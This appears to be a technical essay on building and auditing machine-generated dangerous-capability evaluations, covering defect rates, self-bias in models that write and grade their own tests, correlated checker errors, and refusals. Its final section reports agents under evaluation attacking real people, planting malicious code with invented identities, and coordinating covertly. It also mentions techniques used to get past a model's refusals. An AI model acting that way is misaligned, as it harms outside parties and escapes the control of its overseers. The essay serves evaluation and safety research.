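| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.01 |

The item gives about 100 times less information about the strongest model than about the second one. The item isn't flawed, but running it on models that strong is mostly a waste. The discrimination value is more useful for finding flaws. If it is close to zero, strong and weak models do about equally well, so the item may depend on luck or on a different skill. If it is negative, stronger models do worse, and the answer key is the first thing to check.

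Ellison, Lee and colleagues at RAND (2026) applied this method to biology benchmarks in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*. They found that many tasks were no longer informative, but a frontier of tasks still separated the models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real-world risks. An average over a whole benchmark could easily hide these gains, because the easy tasks, which leave models no room to improve, would dilute them.

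The method has two weaknesses for newly generated items. It needs results from a range of models, and these may share so much training data that they make the same mistakes. The version above also assumes that one ability explains every result. An item about avoiding the police might look faulty in a set that is mostly about microbiology, because passing it depends on a different skill. Evaluators should read an item with a low discrimination value before deleting it.

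### Removing near-copies

The last check compares the items with each other. A common method uses a language model to turn each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A program then removes items whose embeddings are too close together.

In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), duplicate removal cut 14 of 220 generated questions on personal finance (6%), 104 of 800 on corporate finance (13%) and 33 of 1,060 on machine learning (3%). In STAF, 38 of 60 tests were redundant (63%). The two methods define duplicates differently and use very different generators, so there is no reason to expect a standard rate.

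Embeddings catch rewording better than a count of shared words, but they can miss two items that can be solved through the same flaw. Trying each item's solution on the others catches those. This check comes last because it requires working reference solutions, but it makes sense to delete obvious duplicates at the start, before anyone spends money on testing them.

### What a model judge missed

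Asking a language model whether each item is any good would be much cheaper, but the test sets that Perez and colleagues published in 2022 are a warning about relying on its judgment. In 2024, researchers re-examined one collection of about 24,500 multiple-choice questions from these sets, covering 16 subjects such as whether an AI model seeks power. People had written about a third of the questions, and a language model had written the rest.

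GPT-3.5's results differed by an average of 14 percentage points between the human-written and model-written questions, and Claude 3 Haiku's by 23, which suggests that the two sets did not measure the same thing. In the most extreme case, Claude 3 Haiku appeared to seek power on 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

The researchers then had GPT-4o mini rate the questions from 1 to 10. It gave the model-written questions an average of 8.1 and the human-written ones 7.2. But some model-written answers contained labels such as "PICK THIS". The researchers also found missing questions, questions that appeared more than ten times, and whole categories with the answer key reversed, including the category on seeking power. If the 88% came from a reversed key, the real figure was 12%, and most of the gap with the human-written questions disappears.

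The human-written questions had flaws too, so the judge may have been right to rate them lower. But it was told to give a mislabelled question a 3, and readers can't tell from an average of 8.1 that an entire category might be flawed. A simple program could have found the duplicates and the missing questions.

The researchers' own check, which they called limit testing, is more informative. They gave a model the definition of power-seeking and asked it for the most power-seeking answer to each question, then the least. If a question is sound, the model should manage both. When it failed, the question was often confusing or mislabelled, though sometimes the model had refused.

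This work tested inclinations, and the researchers say that limit testing makes sense only for those. Telling a model to be as knowledgeable as possible doesn't give it knowledge it lacks. Evaluators can still use half of the idea for capability tests by telling a model to fail on purpose. If it still passes, the grader is probably accepting answers it should reject.

The models were also old. An early version of Claude wrote the original questions. The gap in results shrank to 2–3 points when the researchers generated new questions with a better model, but only after they matched the subjects of the human-written questions.

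### How many items are defective now?

Recent audits suggest that defects are still common, even in carefully checked benchmarks. The largest audit, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), used Claude Opus 4.7 to search 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks for major defects, defined as those that make a task unsolvable. A smaller audit, *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), used 12 author-confirmed defects in a scientific benchmark.

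| Tasks | Defective | What counts as a defect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89) | 28 (31%) | The task needed repair | Buchanan and colleagues |
| Agents' Last Exam (82) | 27 (33%) | The grader accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one | *Veritas* |
| DeepSWE (106) | 36 (34%) | An incomplete solution got full marks | *Veritas* |
| ScienceAgentBench (102) | 12 defects | The benchmark's authors confirmed it | *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* |
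| 168 benchmarks (34,285) | 8,819 (26%) | A model reported a major defect | Wang and colleagues |
| The 22 on safety and alignment (3,900) | 1,646 (42%) | A model reported a major defect | Wang and colleagues |

Safety and alignment had the highest rate of problems of any field, compared with 13% in mathematics and 14% in coding. About half of the problems in safety and alignment were in the grading, which often relies on model judges and rubrics, whereas mathematics questions mostly have a single right answer that a program can check.

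The two figures based on a model's reports need some adjustment. When people reviewed 56 of the major defects, they fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. If the stricter share held for the whole audit, about 19% of tasks would have a major defect, not 26%. But the auditor also missed problems. On Terminal-Bench 2, an earlier Claude model fully identified only 14 of 21 problems that the maintainers had fixed independently.

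Buchanan and colleagues' auditing system had similar accuracy. Its results imply that it found 20 of the 28 defective tasks and raised 15 false alarms. Its true accuracy may be lower, because the system had helped decide which tasks needed repair. An automated auditor is good enough to tell people which tasks to check first. It should also have access to evidence from running the item. Wang and colleagues' auditor found more major defects when it could read records of agents attempting the tasks, and reviewers fully confirmed 23 of 25 such findings on one coding benchmark. *Veritas* counted a defect only when running an example had confirmed it. It also applied mutation testing to its auditor, using one correct grader and one with a planted defect.

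Some benchmarks are better. In the same audit, only 6 of 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 accepted an answer that the auditors had corrupted, although this counts only one kind of error. Most of these benchmarks were at least partly the work of human experts, so the error rates for fully generated items could be quite different.

The defects tend to make models look weaker than they are. Removing the flagged tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. The effect also varies between agents. On Buchanan and colleagues' trend line for 19 agents, a score of 60% before the repairs corresponds to about 64.5% afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6, running in the harness Claude Code, gained over seven points more than the trend predicted, while the two weakest agents did worse after the repairs. Of the 28 repaired tasks, 19 were hard ones,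 which weak agents rarely solve whether or not the tasks are broken. The defects therefore hid the most ability in strong models, which are the models that dangerous-capability evaluations are mainly meant to test.

### From 7,000 candidates to 1,010

The Biothreat Benchmark Generation project applied several of these checks to items derived from a threat model. Ackerman and colleagues collected more than 7,000 candidates by writing prompts with the help of web searches, having people play attackers, and searching existing benchmarks. They kept about one in seven after removing duplicates, testing whether each remaining item could show uplift, and then checking general quality.

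The uplift test is a version of the third check that uses a search engine in place of the model that lacks the capability. Ackerman and colleagues call an item "diagnostic" if somebody using ordinary search tools can't easily answer it. They kept an item if the information was not on the web, if the question needed analysis beyond a simple search, if finding everything would take hours, or if the search had produced a wrong answer.

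This filter ties the items to the threat model's baseline, which most benchmarks don't attempt. Its results will go out of date as search tools improve, particularly now that many of them include a language model. An evaluator who reuses the items should rerun the filter on a sample of them.

In the pilot, Ackerman and colleagues ran the items on one openly available model, which, for security reasons, they didn't name. They used techniques to get past its refusals, and it refused about 8.1% of the prompts. Fifteen experts then rated 942 answers. On scales of 0 to 10, the answers averaged 7.32 for accuracy, 4.75 for completeness and 3.43 for how hazardous they would be if made public.

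An answer counted as worrying if it reached the threshold on all three scales. At a cautious threshold of 6, 10.0% of answers were worrying, compared with 1.0% at a threshold of 8. Ackerman and colleagues concluded that the model currently posed a fairly low risk.

That conclusion depends a lot on how the ratings are combined. Counting answers that are either hazardous or both accurate and complete raises the shares to 47.6% and 14.3%. It also matters whether the worrying answers, about 94 of them at the cautious threshold, add up to instructions for one task. Ackerman and colleagues criticized older benchmarks on this same point. They broke the results down by category, and the share of worrying answers ranged from 16.0% in weaponization to zero in operational security. But judging by the percentages, operational security had only about 29 answers, so finding none worrying is compatible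 with a true rate of up to about 10%.

The pilot provides less evidence about the quality of the items than about the model. It tested only one model, so it can't show whether the items separate strong models from weak ones. The items also come without reference answers, partly for security and partly to keep them out of training data. When an answer is incomplete, the rating alone doesn't show whether the model failed or the question required something nobody could supply. The team also excluded nonsensical answers, such as a few in which the model mistook the bacterium *Brucella* for Brussels sprouts. Those look like the model's mistakes, and if the items were sound, they should have counted as failures.

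### What invalid items do to a score

Suppose a writer model produces 1,000 items, and experts check a random sample of 60 and find none invalid. If 5% of all the items were invalid, the chance of this result would be only about 4.6% (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). The experts can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the items are invalid, which still allows for nearly 50 invalid items. To lower that limit to 1%, they would need to check 299 items and find none invalid.

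Experts who review the generated tests may not notice every flaw. If they notice 70% of flaws, they could find none in a sample of 60 even when as many as about 7% of all items are invalid. Models that check each other's work may also miss the same flaws, so adding more models helps less than it would if they missed different ones.

Suppose the threat model sets the threshold for concern at a 50% pass rate, and the target model would pass 55% of sound items. If 15% of the items are unsolvable, the model will score about 47% (0.85 × 55%) and fall below the threshold. A model would need to pass almost 59% of sound items to reach it.

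Shortcuts push the other way. Suppose another 10% of the items have a shortcut that every model finds, which leaves 75% sound.

| True success rate | Score with 15% unsolvable | Score with 10% shortcuts as well |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 25% |
| 55% | 47% | 51% |
| 90% | 77% | 78% |

The model with a true rate of 55% is back above the threshold, but only because two errors nearly cancel out. In this example, the score is too high for any model with a true rate below 40% and too low for any model with a true rate above 40%. This narrows the gap between the scores of weak and strong models, so the tests also understate how fast models are improving.

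Fixing only one kind of flaw can make the score less accurate. If the evaluators find the shortcuts and delete those items, the model's score drops to about 46%, below the threshold again. This could easily happen, because undeserved passes are easier to spot than undeserved failures. Evaluators who audit passes should audit at least as many failures.

Evaluators can also allow for flaws they haven't found. If a sample of 60 items contains no flaws, up to 5% of all the items could still be unsolvable, and a model that truly meets a 50% threshold could score as low as 47.5%, before any allowance for chance. Evaluators should treat a score between 47.5% and 50% as a reason to check more items rather than as a pass for the developer.

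## When the same model writes, takes and grades the test

Suppose the bank card's programmer misreads "three wrong PINs in a row" as "three wrong PINs in total". If the tester derives the tests from the programmer's design, the tests will contain the same mistake, and the faulty card will pass. Utting and colleagues therefore want the test model to be somewhat independent of any model the developers used to build the system. Testers usually write the test model directly from the requirements, or reuse a few parts of the developers' model and check those against the requirements again.

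A language model that writes, takes and grades the same test breaks this rule completely. One result is oracles that copy a program's faulty behaviour, but a shared error can also enter through the choice of questions, their wording and the grading. A second author helps only if the two make different mistakes, and software engineers found long ago that this is hard to arrange.

### Mistakes that separate authors share

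Some safety-critical systems use N-version programming, which means running several separately written programs and accepting the output that most of them produce. This works best if the programs rarely fail on the same input, an assumption Knight and Leveson tested in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decided from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a reference program.

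Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of those tests eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were about geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these angles. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities, so having different teachers didn't prevent them. Knight and Leveson also didn't think an unclear specification was to blame, since an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities.

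The experiment used only one small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. The experiment tested only whether failures are independent, which is a narrower question than whether the method is useful.

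Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. On the next million tests, two or more programs failed the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected. The most common mistake was again about geometry. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs measured the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different developers made this mistake in all three languages.

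Majority voting still helped. A single program failed an average of 387 times, and a group of three failed 131 times. Partly independent authors are clearly better than one author, but evaluators shouldn't calculate the benefit as if the authors were fully independent.

### Every model ranks itself first

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, measured what happens when the same model writes, takes and grades a test. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 on translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, a task unrelated to dangerous capabilities. Each model wrote 200 texts in each language. All three models translated every text, and the model that had written the texts graded the translations from 1 to 6.

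The researchers turned the grades into ranks, with 1 the best, and averaged them. They defined self-bias as the average rank a model gives itself minus the average rank the other two give it, so a negative number means the model favours itself. Claude gave itself an average rank of 1.123 but got 1.564 on Gemini's test and 1.782 on GPT-4.1's, so its self-bias is 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782)/2 = −0.550.

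| Model ranked | On Gemini's test | On GPT-4.1's test | On Claude's test | Self-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 | −0.261 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 | −0.294 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 | −0.550 |

Each model came first on its own test, so anyone who used only one of these tests to choose a translator would have chosen the model that wrote that test.

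To separate writing from grading, Xu and colleagues also used an independent translation metric to score the texts the models had written, and had the models grade translations of texts people had written.

| What the model does | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Grades only | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Writes and grades | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

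All three models had a significantly larger bias when they both wrote and graded than when they only wrote. The researchers conclude that the two biases compound. That fits Claude's results well, but the other two models were more biased when they only graded. The comparison is rough because the human-written texts were different, but it suggests that grading contributes more to the bias than writing does.

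The researchers give two reasons why writing the test is enough to cause bias. One is that a model avoids what it can't do. When the models had to write a reference translation along with each text, they produced texts that were easier to translate. For Gemini's Bemba texts, the metric's error score fell from 8.49 to 2.73, but the change was much smaller for the other two models.

The other reason is that each model has a recognisable style. Its texts resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts, even when the topics differed and the prompt asked for variety. In Bemba and Aymara, 22.3% of Gemini's texts got stuck repeating the same phrases, compared with 5.8% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. Gemini was somewhat better than the other models at cleaning up its own repetitive texts when translating them, which raised its score.

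The "true" ranking in this study is based only on the judgments of two other models, which have their own biases. The writing-only result is more reliable because its grading metric is unrelated to any of the three models.

### Wrong answers that the writer repeats

In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied mathematics and general knowledge questions with answer keys, which are closer to a capability evaluation. Seven models wrote tests and took them. The researchers divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models, then compared this ratio with the model's ratio on a human-written test. On average, the ratio was 0.103 higher on a model's own mathematics test and 0.058 higher on its own knowledge test.

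They then isolated three possible causes. To measure the effect of style, they had the model reword human-written questions. To measure the effect of topic choice, they used the model's own questions but had another model, o3-mini, reword and answer them in place of people. To measure the effect of wrong answers in the key, they kept the human-written questions and had the model write the key.

| Cause | Share in mathematics | Share in general knowledge |
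|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key | 67% | 80% |
| Choice of topics | 18% | 11% |
| Style | 15% | 9% |

Wrong answers in the key matter most because a model tends to repeat them when it takes the test.

To reduce self-bias, Yuan and colleagues propose SILENCER, which uses several models to write the test. The models pool topic ideas, reword each other's questions and compare answers before settling on an answer key. The system then combines their tests, giving more weight to those whose results agree with the combined set. Across all experiments, average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009, and the correlation with results on human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

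Most of the reduction in self-bias came from combining the tests. In mathematics, the three fixes to individual questions reduced it only from 0.121 to 0.100, and combining the tests with equal weights then cut it to 0.022. Self-bias also fell with more writers, from 0.030 with three to 0.005 with seven.

But removing self-bias raised the share of correct answers in the keys only from 87.7% to 89.2%, as judged by o3-mini. If the remaining errors affect every model equally, the ranking of models may still be right. They still matter in a dangerous-capability evaluation, though, because it usually compares one model with a fixed threshold.

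### Do graders really favour their own answers?

A grader may choose its own answers because they are better or because it is guessing. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known studies and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to graders' uncertainty. Half of the reported effects were no longer statistically significant after correction for this uncertainty. This is a serious criticism of the older studies, but some evidence of bias remains.

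Detailed rubrics don't seem to remove the problem. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds self-preference on HealthBench and on a coding benchmark, both much closer to capability testing than translation is. Familiar wording didn't fully explain the bias, which was stronger when graders recognised their own work. Researchers still disagree about the cause, as *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) explains. According to that paper's title, labels saying who wrote an answer can bias a grader in either direction, so evaluators should at least remove them.

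A model with a stake in the result might also write weak tests on purpose, though the evidence for this is indirect. In *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), a grader that had been told which summary was its own still preferred it. This is a bias in grading and doesn't show that a model would weaken a test on purpose.

### How far the translation results carry over

Xu and colleagues measured much less self-bias when the models wrote in English. It stayed within about 0.15 of zero for translation from English into Bemba and Aymara. They found a similar pattern with open-ended chatbot questions, although GPT-4.1's bias was about −0.2 in English, Korean and Bemba alike.

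The researchers link the bias to how well a model writes in a language. A model that is weak in Bemba relies on a few familiar patterns, and a model with little knowledge of an unusual kind of attack may do the same in perfect English. If so, the bias could matter for dangerous-capability items even though most are in English or code, and it would be worst on the hardest ones. This is a guess, since none of these studies tested dangerous capabilities.

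The grading bias should carry over to any test where a model grades written answers, such as laboratory protocols, but not to a test like Zero Energy, where a program compares two strings. A model's tendency to avoid what it can't do seems most likely to carry over, because it doesn't depend on language or the grader.

### Which way the error goes

Self-bias makes a model's own score too high, which is a false alarm when the test measures a dangerous capability. But a writer model also leaves out dangers it can't identify, which can hide a capability. Suppose it identifies only 60% of the tasks that matter for a threat, and every test item comes from that 60%. The figures below are invented.

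| Target model | Success on tasks the writer thinks of | Success on the rest | True success rate | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The writer itself | 70% | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| A model from another developer | 50% | 80% | 62% | 50% |

With a threshold of 60%, the test would raise a false alarm about the model that wrote it and clear the more dangerous model. The total score doesn't reveal either error.

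A model's score on a test it wrote can also be too low. A model that works for hours with tools may find a route it would never have listed when writing the test, much as the models on Zero Energy found attack paths that AISI hadn't planted. A grader can accept a mistake it would make itself, which raises the score, or reject a sound method it doesn't recognise, which lowers it. Evaluators therefore can't correct for self-bias by subtracting a fixed amount from the score.

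### What a second checker is worth

Evaluators often ask a second model to check the items. If two checkers each miss a share *p* of the flawed items, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of flawed items. Together they miss 1% if their misses are independent, but 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% if their misses have a correlation of 0.5. If 200 of 1,000 generated items are flawed, one checker leaves 20 of them undetected. Adding the second reduces that to two if the misses are independent, or 11 if the correlation is 0.5.

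A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for today's best models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026, *Agreement Overstates Evidence*) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. The models were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

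Adding more models helps less and less because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

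These studies measured judgements about text, and the correlation could differ for flaws in test items. For example, a program that runs the reference solution should miss quite different flaws from a model that only reads the item.

A weaker checker can be more useful than another strong one if it makes different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models, which were wrong about a third of the time. A more general version of the formula gives a joint miss rate of about 4.3%, compared with 5.5%, if the second checker misses a third of the flaws and its errors have a correlation of 0.07 with the first checker's. The weaker checker would probably also raise many false alarms, so evaluators should use it to flag items for review rather than give it an equal vote.

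### Which roles to separate

| Remedy | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A writer from another developer | Items that suit the target model | Mistakes and gaps that the developers' models share |
| A separate model for each role | Answers and grades that repeat the writer's mistakes | The same shared mistakes |
| A diversity filter | Repetitive style | Wrong answers, biased grading and missing topics |
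| People for chosen branches | Gaps common to language models | Mistakes that people share, and high costs |

Grading is the first role to separate from the others, because it seems to cause the most bias and is often the easiest to reassign. When the translation study used an independent metric for grading, Claude's self-bias fell from −0.550 to −0.093. For a capability test, a program that checks the result is even better.

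Giving one model several roles under different prompts is a poor substitute for using different models. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems and combined the programs by majority vote. Groups of five programs from different models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% for five programs from one model. Varying the prompt made almost no difference. The programs' failures also overlapped more on unusual inputs, so using different models may help least on the difficult cases.

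Using models from different developers doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, despite no known public connection between them. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, so this problem may grow as models improve. Before relying on a pair of models, evaluators should measure how much their errors overlap on items with known answers.

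Xu and colleagues tested a diversity filter that keeps the 50 texts out of 200 that least resemble the writer's other texts. Compared with keeping the 50 most similar texts, this reduced all three models' bias from writing the test. But when the models also graded, Claude's self-bias was still −0.600 and GPT-4.1's barely changed. A filter can also only choose among items the writer has produced, so it may thin out the near-copies in a coverage table but can't add methods the writer didn't produce.

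If several models write items, evaluators can look for self-bias by reporting each target model's score separately for each writer. Suppose a target model passes 70% of its own items and 55% of everyone else's, while other target models pass about 55% of both sets. The extra 15 points are probably self-bias, and leaving out each target model's own items would remove most of it. Evaluators can't use this comparison to find a danger that all the writers missed.

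People are the best remedy for that, because their mistakes vary more. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three developers had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters. Having people write every item would be too expensive, so evaluators should have experts write items for the branches of the attack tree where a shared gap would do the most harm. In the data theft example, those are steps A and D, which every known route requires. The experts should write their items before they see the model's, or they may copy its assumptions.

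## Refusals, sensitive content and safe running

Experts may also have to write some branches because a writer model can refuse to, most likely on the steps that matter most in a threat model. A rule-based tool, by contrast, produces a test for every path through its Petri net, however dangerous the path. A writer model may also comply but soften the item, for example by asking what a kind of attack is called instead of asking the target model to carry one out.

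A refusal leaves a step without tests. Softening is harder to notice because the step still has tests, but nearly every model passes them, so they can't distinguish a model that can carry out the step from one that has only seen descriptions of it.

### How unevenly models refuse

In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 107 biology tasks. Sixty-one were routine analyses adapted from published research, and 46 were fictional requests with a concealed hazard, usually in an attached file. They tested 16 configurations, each a model in a particular harness, three times on every task. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

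Most of the refusals came from the model providers' filters, which can block a request before the model has reasoned about it. The filters seem to react to words like "pathogen", which were common in routine tasks, while the real hazards were in the data. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%.

These figures come from models asked to solve tasks that fourteen human experts wrote, so they don't show how often a model would refuse to write one. That rate could be lower, since a question reveals less than its answer. But a good item needs a reference solution, and asking a model to write one is much the same as asking it to solve the task. Threat models also contain many of the words that seem to trigger filters, so a filter could block a request for a fairly mild item just because the threat model is attached.

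Explaining the purpose may not reduce refusals much. In a second set of runs, Wintermute and colleagues asked the agents only to judge whether to accept or refuse each task on safety grounds. The filters still caused most of the refusals, and GPT-5.5's filters again blocked 40% of the routine tasks.

### Finding the gap

Evaluators can find these gaps by counting refusals for each branch of the threat model and measuring how hard the finished items are. The table gives invented figures for the four steps of the data theft: getting in (A), gaining wider access (B or C) and taking the data out (D). The reference model is an older model with well-known abilities.

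| Step | Requests | Refusals | Items written | Reference model passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 4 | 46 | 35% |
| B | 50 | 30 | 20 | 40% |
| C | 50 | 2 | 48 | 85% |
| D | 50 | 5 | 45 | 30% |

Step B has an obvious gap. Step C looks complete, but its items are suspiciously easy. Step C might just be easier than the other steps, so an expert should write around ten items for it as a comparison. If the reference model passes only three of those, the writer model probably made its own items too easy, although experts can also make items harder than the threat model requires.

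Counting requests as well as finished items is important because a count of finished items leaves out refusals. At this refusal rate, a program that kept going until it had 50 items for step B would need about 125 requests, and its coverage table would show no gaps. But the 50 items would be the ones the model did not refuse to write, which are probably the mildest.

Refusals also take some work to count, because each provider's filter signals a block differently and models don't refuse consistently from one run to the next. Wintermute and colleagues used a program to recognise the blocks and a language model to find the tested model's own refusals in the remaining records.

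### Other ways to get the items

One option is to write the tests with a model that has fewer safeguards. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute can disable developers' cyber filters because it is a trusted testing partner. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a forum post on good practice, recommends testing "helpful-only" models, versions that developers haven't trained to refuse. The post is about the models being tested, but a helpful-only model could also write the tests.

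Few organisations have that kind of access, so outsiders couldn't regenerate the tests to check them. The model that writes the tests and the model being tested may also come from the same developer, which brings back self-bias. Running an open-weight model on the evaluators' own computers avoids the provider's filter and keeps the threat model in-house, but that model will usually be weaker than the best commercial ones and may lack the knowledge to write hard items.

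Human authors are the most reliable choice for a restricted branch, but also the slowest. The 14 experts behind BioSecBench-Refusal wrote fewer than eight tasks each, while a coverage criterion can require a hundred in one branch. Evaluators can save the experts' time by having them write only the sensitive core of each item, such as the flaw or the altered protocol. The writer model can then produce the company, the staff and the emails without seeing the core, though someone still has to check that the two parts fit together.

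The other option is a stand-in, a harmless task that is meant to require the same skill as the dangerous one. For example, a tester might ask for help with a laboratory procedure on a harmless bacterium. A writer model is less likely to refuse to write these tasks, and they are safer to share.

### What a stand-in must share with the real step

A stand-in task is informative only if success on it correlates with success on the real step. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that completing a task proves a model can do at least that task, but it is unclear how far the ability carries over to other contexts. Statistics can support predictions about tasks drawn from the same set, but a stand-in by definition comes from a different set than the real step.

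Above all, the stand-in should present the same obstacle as the real step. If novices fail at the real step because they can't diagnose a failed experiment, the stand-in has to include a failed experiment to diagnose. It should also have a similar amount of published advice available. A harmless bacterium commonly grown in teaching laboratories has far more than a dangerous one, so a model could do well on the stand-in by repeating what it has read.

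Test conditions also affect what an evaluation measures. According to Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, the institute moved from public hacking challenges to its own simulated networks partly because the challenges were unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing defenders who monitor the network. In step D of the data theft, for example, the model has to take the data out "unnoticed". If nobody is monitoring the simulated network, the test only measures whether the model can copy files.

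Evaluators can't conclude much from a stand-in task unless they know whether it is harder or easier than the real step. A model that fails a harder stand-in may still manage the real step, so the failure isn't reassuring. A pass on an easier stand-in isn't worrying, because the model may still fail the real step.

The best way to check whether a harmless stand-in predicts performance on the real task is for a few approved testers to run both on several models in a secure setting. If the scores agree closely, other evaluators can use the stand-in alone. Evaluators should repeat the comparison when developers change how they train models, because the scores may stop agreeing. For example, a model trained on filtered text, like those in *Deep Ignorance*, could do well on the stand-in and badly on the real task. Evaluators should also write down why they expect the stand-in to work. *Declare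 and Justify* (2024), which describes evaluation as a move from threats to proxy tasks, argues that effective regulation requires explicit assumptions.

### Threat models and items as hazards

A good threat model could help an attacker. An attack tree that lists every known route, marks the essential steps and records where AI helps most would save someone a lot of planning, even if every fact in it is public. The generated test items add to the risk, and the reference solutions that prove them solvable are usually more dangerous than the questions. A pipeline that uses a commercial writer model also sends parts of the threat model to another company with every request.

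Ackerman and colleagues published the structure of their biothreat framework but held back some of the evidence for it. They report that in earlier experiments, leading models gave a large amount of operational help in several biothreat scenarios, which supports their argument for testing non-biological tasks such as target selection. They don't describe the experiments, citing non-disclosure and security concerns. Those are good reasons, but readers can't tell how much the models helped or what baseline the experiments used.

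Wintermute and colleagues have published two of their 107 tasks and restrict access to the full set. If an outsider checked two randomly chosen tasks and found no flaws, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that at most about 78% of the set is flawed. The two published tasks are even weaker evidence because the researchers chose them as examples.

Withholding test items is a serious drawback because it makes defects harder for outsiders to find, and auditors have found many defects even in benchmarks that anyone can read. As a reasonable compromise, *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* suggests that where publishing the items would be dangerous, developers should publish a small subset and offer more information to other developers, governments and relevant auditors. For machine-written tests, the auditors need the environments and reference solutions as well as the questions,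 or they can't run the checks that find most defects. Evaluators can also publish figures of little use to an attacker, such as the number of refusals in each branch and the share of sampled items that an outside auditor found invalid.

### When agents act outside the test

Evaluators run agents in a sandbox, which AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* defines as an isolated environment for testing and monitoring AI behaviour. In 2026, agents in several evaluations reached real people and companies anyway.

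On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a system running a cyber evaluation. The agents were supposed to attack a simulated network, but in 10 of 122 runs they also acted against real people and organisations on the internet, 19 times in all. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had started three days earlier.

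Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Nine in 43 may overstate how often Mythos 5 would begin an attack like this by itself, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used. Agents also shared information in another incident that month, when OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate their attack on Hugging Face over several days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

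None of AISI's agents broke out of its sandbox. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and turned off the developers' filters to measure the most the models could do. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* points out that acting outside the scope of a task is a different problem from escaping a sandbox, and that a stronger sandbox doesn't help much when agents are already allowed internet access.

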